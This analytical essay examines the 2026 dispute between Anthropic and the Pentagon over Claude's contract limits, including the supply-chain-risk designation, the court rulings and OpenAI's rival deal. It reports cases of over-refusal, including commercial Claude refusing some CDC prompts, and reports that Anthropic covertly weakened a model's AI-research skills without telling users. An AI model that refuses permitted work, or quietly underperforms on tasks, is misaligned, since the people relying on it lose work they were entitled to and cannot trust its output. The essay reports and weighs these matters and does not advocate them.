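In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses", a term that Hegseth's January memorandum later required in all AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording with Emil Michael for three months and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if the two sides couldn't agree.

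Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would treat it as a danger to national security. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

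Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he argued that some uses of AI can undermine democratic values and that others are beyond what current technology can do safely and reliably.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. Both allowed a phase-out of up to six months. Anthropic received formal notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here".

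Both sides were evidently willing to accept large losses over two clauses. Anthropic told the court that it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers, and billions of dollars of its total revenue for 2026. The Pentagon was giving up a model that its secretary had just praised.

### OpenAI's agreement

Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon. It accepted the wording that Anthropic had rejected, which allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. OpenAI also said the models may not be used for mass surveillance of Americans, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring.

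OpenAI's published contract language on weapons is narrower than that list suggests. It bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Pentagon policy doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons, but requires designs that let people exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. Anthropic's ban applied even where policy would have allowed the weapon. On surveillance, the first version of OpenAI's contract language mainly cited existing law, and within days OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI says later changes in law or policy would not loosen these limits.

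OpenAI relies more on technical controls than Anthropic did. Its models run only in the cloud, behind safety filters that OpenAI maintains, and OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside the users. Amodei dismissed this "safety layer" as "safety theater" in a memo to staff that leaked in March. The criticism has some merit, because a filter that checks a request to identify vehicles in an image can't detect whether a person will approve the strike that follows. The engineers might be able to tell, if they can see how the Pentagon has connected the model to other systems.

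On paper, OpenAI's limits are weaker than Anthropic's, but OpenAI has more practical means of interfering with its models while the Pentagon is using them. If the Pentagon's main fear had been a supplier's technical power, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried it more. The difference seems to be who decides which lawful uses are acceptable. The Pentagon could reasonably answer that a supplier that has accepted its terms has less reason to interfere, but that is a judgement about the supplier's attitude, not its technology.

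### What each side said about usefulness

Anthropic based its case against autonomous weapons on reliability. In January Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and that Anthropic was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. A model may be reliable enough to summarise reports but far from reliable enough to kill without human approval. Amodei gave no error rate in his public statement to support the claim.

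The surveillance ban had a different basis from the limit on autonomous weapons. Anthropic worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which would be a fault in the model. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to cover. More reliable models would weaken the argument against autonomous weapons but make this second concern about surveillance more serious. Anthropic's objections were also not purely technical, since it told the court that removing the limits would betray the purpose for which its founders created it.

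If Anthropic is right about reliability, the Pentagon loses little from the weapons ban, because a competent commander wouldn't use Claude that way yet. But the Pentagon can reply that it doesn't need a contract to stop it from acting foolishly, and that it would have to renegotiate the ban once models improve.

Michael set out the Pentagon's case in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of an operation, and that the department would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He also wrote that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operational decisions. He later explained that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. An air-defence crew would have little use for an exception that required a telephone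 call.

Michael's other example was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record connect this to Palantir and the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael took the question as a sign that the company might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection to that use. Judge Lin noted that Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop it.

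Whether such a risk justifies changing suppliers depends on the alternatives. Let V₁ be the value of Claude's work over some period and V₂ the value of the best substitute's, let q₁ and q₂ be the chances that each fails during an operation, and let L be the loss from a failure. Switching makes sense when

(q₁ − q₂)L > V₁ − V₂.

If Claude's work is worth 100, the substitute's is worth 90 and a failure does 500 in damage, the Pentagon should switch only if Claude is more than 2 percentage points likelier to fail than the substitute. If a failure would do enough damage, even a tiny difference in risk would justify switching. This is the Pentagon's best argument, but it still requires some difference. In San Francisco the government conceded that Claude was no riskier, as a technology, than any other "black box" model, so its distrust of the company was the only remaining reason to think Claude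 was likelier to fail.

The dispute offers much less evidence about whether safety training makes a model perform worse. The one refusal problem that Judge Lin describes in any detail occurred in 2025, when the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial Claude and it refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to fix the problem. This was over-refusal by a model set up for the public, like the models in the refusal tests, so it doesn't show how Claude Gov would have performed with less safety training.

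### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge them in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do to the product | Sabotage it, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
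| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | Set aside, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

#### The August ruling in San Francisco

Judge Lin found that Anthropic didn't meet the definition in the first law. The company had submitted evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government did not rebut this. A deployed model is also static, so it can't "drift" in the way Michael's memo had warned. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before approving. The government largely abandoned the claim about back doors.

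Judge Lin also ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Hegseth had attacked the company's "rhetoric" and "ideology" in his announcement, and Michael had listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk in his memo. She struck down the wider ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic too, but said the Pentagon remains free to choose its suppliers. If she is right about the motive, the designation is poor evidence that Anthropic's limits made Claude less useful, because officials may have wanted mainly to make an example of a critic.

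#### The September ruling in Washington

The second law is broader, and two of the three appeals judges thought it covered Anthropic. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the company builds restrictions into Claude that stop it from performing tasks, and that these had blocked government users more than once. The dispute over the operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

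The case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The majority held that manipulation requires no bad motive. Katsas accepted that Anthropic may shape Claude with noble intentions, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On this reading, a developer manipulates a product when it trains the product to refuse something its customer wants.

Anthropic answered that it has no remote switch. The majority replied that Anthropic doesn't need one, because it reshapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using models "trapped in amber". This argument is stronger than the one about back doors, because a military that doesn't adopt new models soon falls behind, and each new model includes whatever the developer has changed.

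The majority's argument combines Anthropic's two bans, which were contract terms that Claude Gov did not enforce, with the refusals that blocked government users, which came from training and filters. A developer could turn a contract term into a trained refusal in the next version, but that is a prediction about what Anthropic might do. The court also pointed to the constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude. *Claude's Constitution* says that it is meant for the general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it, so it may be an imperfect guide to the model the Pentagon was using.

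Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it covers only subversive and deceptive acts. In the same way, a sign that bans "knives, guns and other implements" from a courtroom probably doesn't ban pens. She thought Congress did not mean to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

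The text partly supports each side. Congress wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary", which favours the majority. But it is hard to see why Congress included "maliciously" in the same list if innocent changes count as manipulation. The majority's reading also applies well beyond Anthropic, because every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. In EdgeRunner's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused far more of the veterans' questions than Claude did.

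The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions on the first law, but the two courts disagree about motive. The majority found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for the company's views on regulating AI. The record contains evidence for both explanations, since Michael complains in the memo about both the terms and the publicity.

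#### The petition for rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) summarises its four arguments. Anthropic says the ruling gives the defence secretary almost unchecked power over contractors, and that the Pentagon skipped the advance notice the law requires. It also argues that it received less due process than alleged foreign terrorist organisations, and that the judges overlooked Hegseth's own words about the company's ideology. Frazier, writing in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, adds that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress's own statements about the law point to different threats.

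The case was still open in mid-November, according to the docket in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably take the case, because the court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The second designation stands until the full court takes the case.

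### Whether a new version could hide a change

The majority's point about retraining can be checked against Anthropic's conduct elsewhere, some of which supports the Pentagon. In June, Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had covertly limited how well its new commercial model, Claude Fable 5, could be used for AI research. Anthropic reversed the policy a day after the model's public release. In November, users complained that Claude was sabotaging their machine-learning work. According to Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*, a company spokesperson replied that Anthropic doesn't degrade such answers while the model is in use but had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training.

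Together, the two cases show that a developer can weaken a particular skill in a new version and that customers may not learn of it beforehand. Neither case involved Claude Gov or a military task, and Anthropic had safety reasons for restricting AI research. The Pentagon's tests before deployment would catch a weakened skill only if they covered it. Testing how well a model summarizes reports, for example, would not reveal that it had become worse at writing low-level code for processors.

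Every developer that trains its own models poses this risk. A contract could require the supplier to disclose all deliberate limits, and the Pentagon could test each new version on the same military tasks and compare its scores with the previous version's. Judge Lin found nothing in the record about which less drastic measures the Pentagon had considered. The appeals court accepted that Hegseth could prefer a clean break to the delay and expense of examining every use of Claude.

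Thayer (2026), who filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the appeal, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. This case for the clean break doesn't depend on secret changes, and it would apply even to a supplier as open about its limits as Anthropic was about these two. But disclosure does reduce the uncertainty, because planners who know that a contract forbids two uses can arrange other ways to do those jobs.

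### Relying on Claude while objecting to its terms

The Pentagon kept using Claude in operations against Iran after declaring it a risk. Claude did this work with its safety training in place and under a contract that contained both bans, so neither the training nor the contract had made it useless for intelligence and planning in a large campaign. But the campaign does not show whether a less restricted model would have done better.

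Continued use of Claude during a war weakens the Pentagon's argument that Anthropic might sabotage the model in mid-operation, because a commander who believed this would be very unlikely to keep using it. It does less to weaken the argument about what the company might put into future versions, since a commander with only that fear could reasonably keep the tested version until a replacement was ready.

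Other official conduct is harder to reconcile with fear of the technology. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a law firm's summary of the San Francisco case, reports that government lawyers told the court the first designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system. Hidden flaws in that software could do as much damage as a model that refused an order.

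In April, Anthropic offered its new Mythos model to government agencies for cyber defence. Judge Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying it that month. The Pentagon's lawyers said they could not trust Anthropic to train new versions of its models, and Mythos was such a version.
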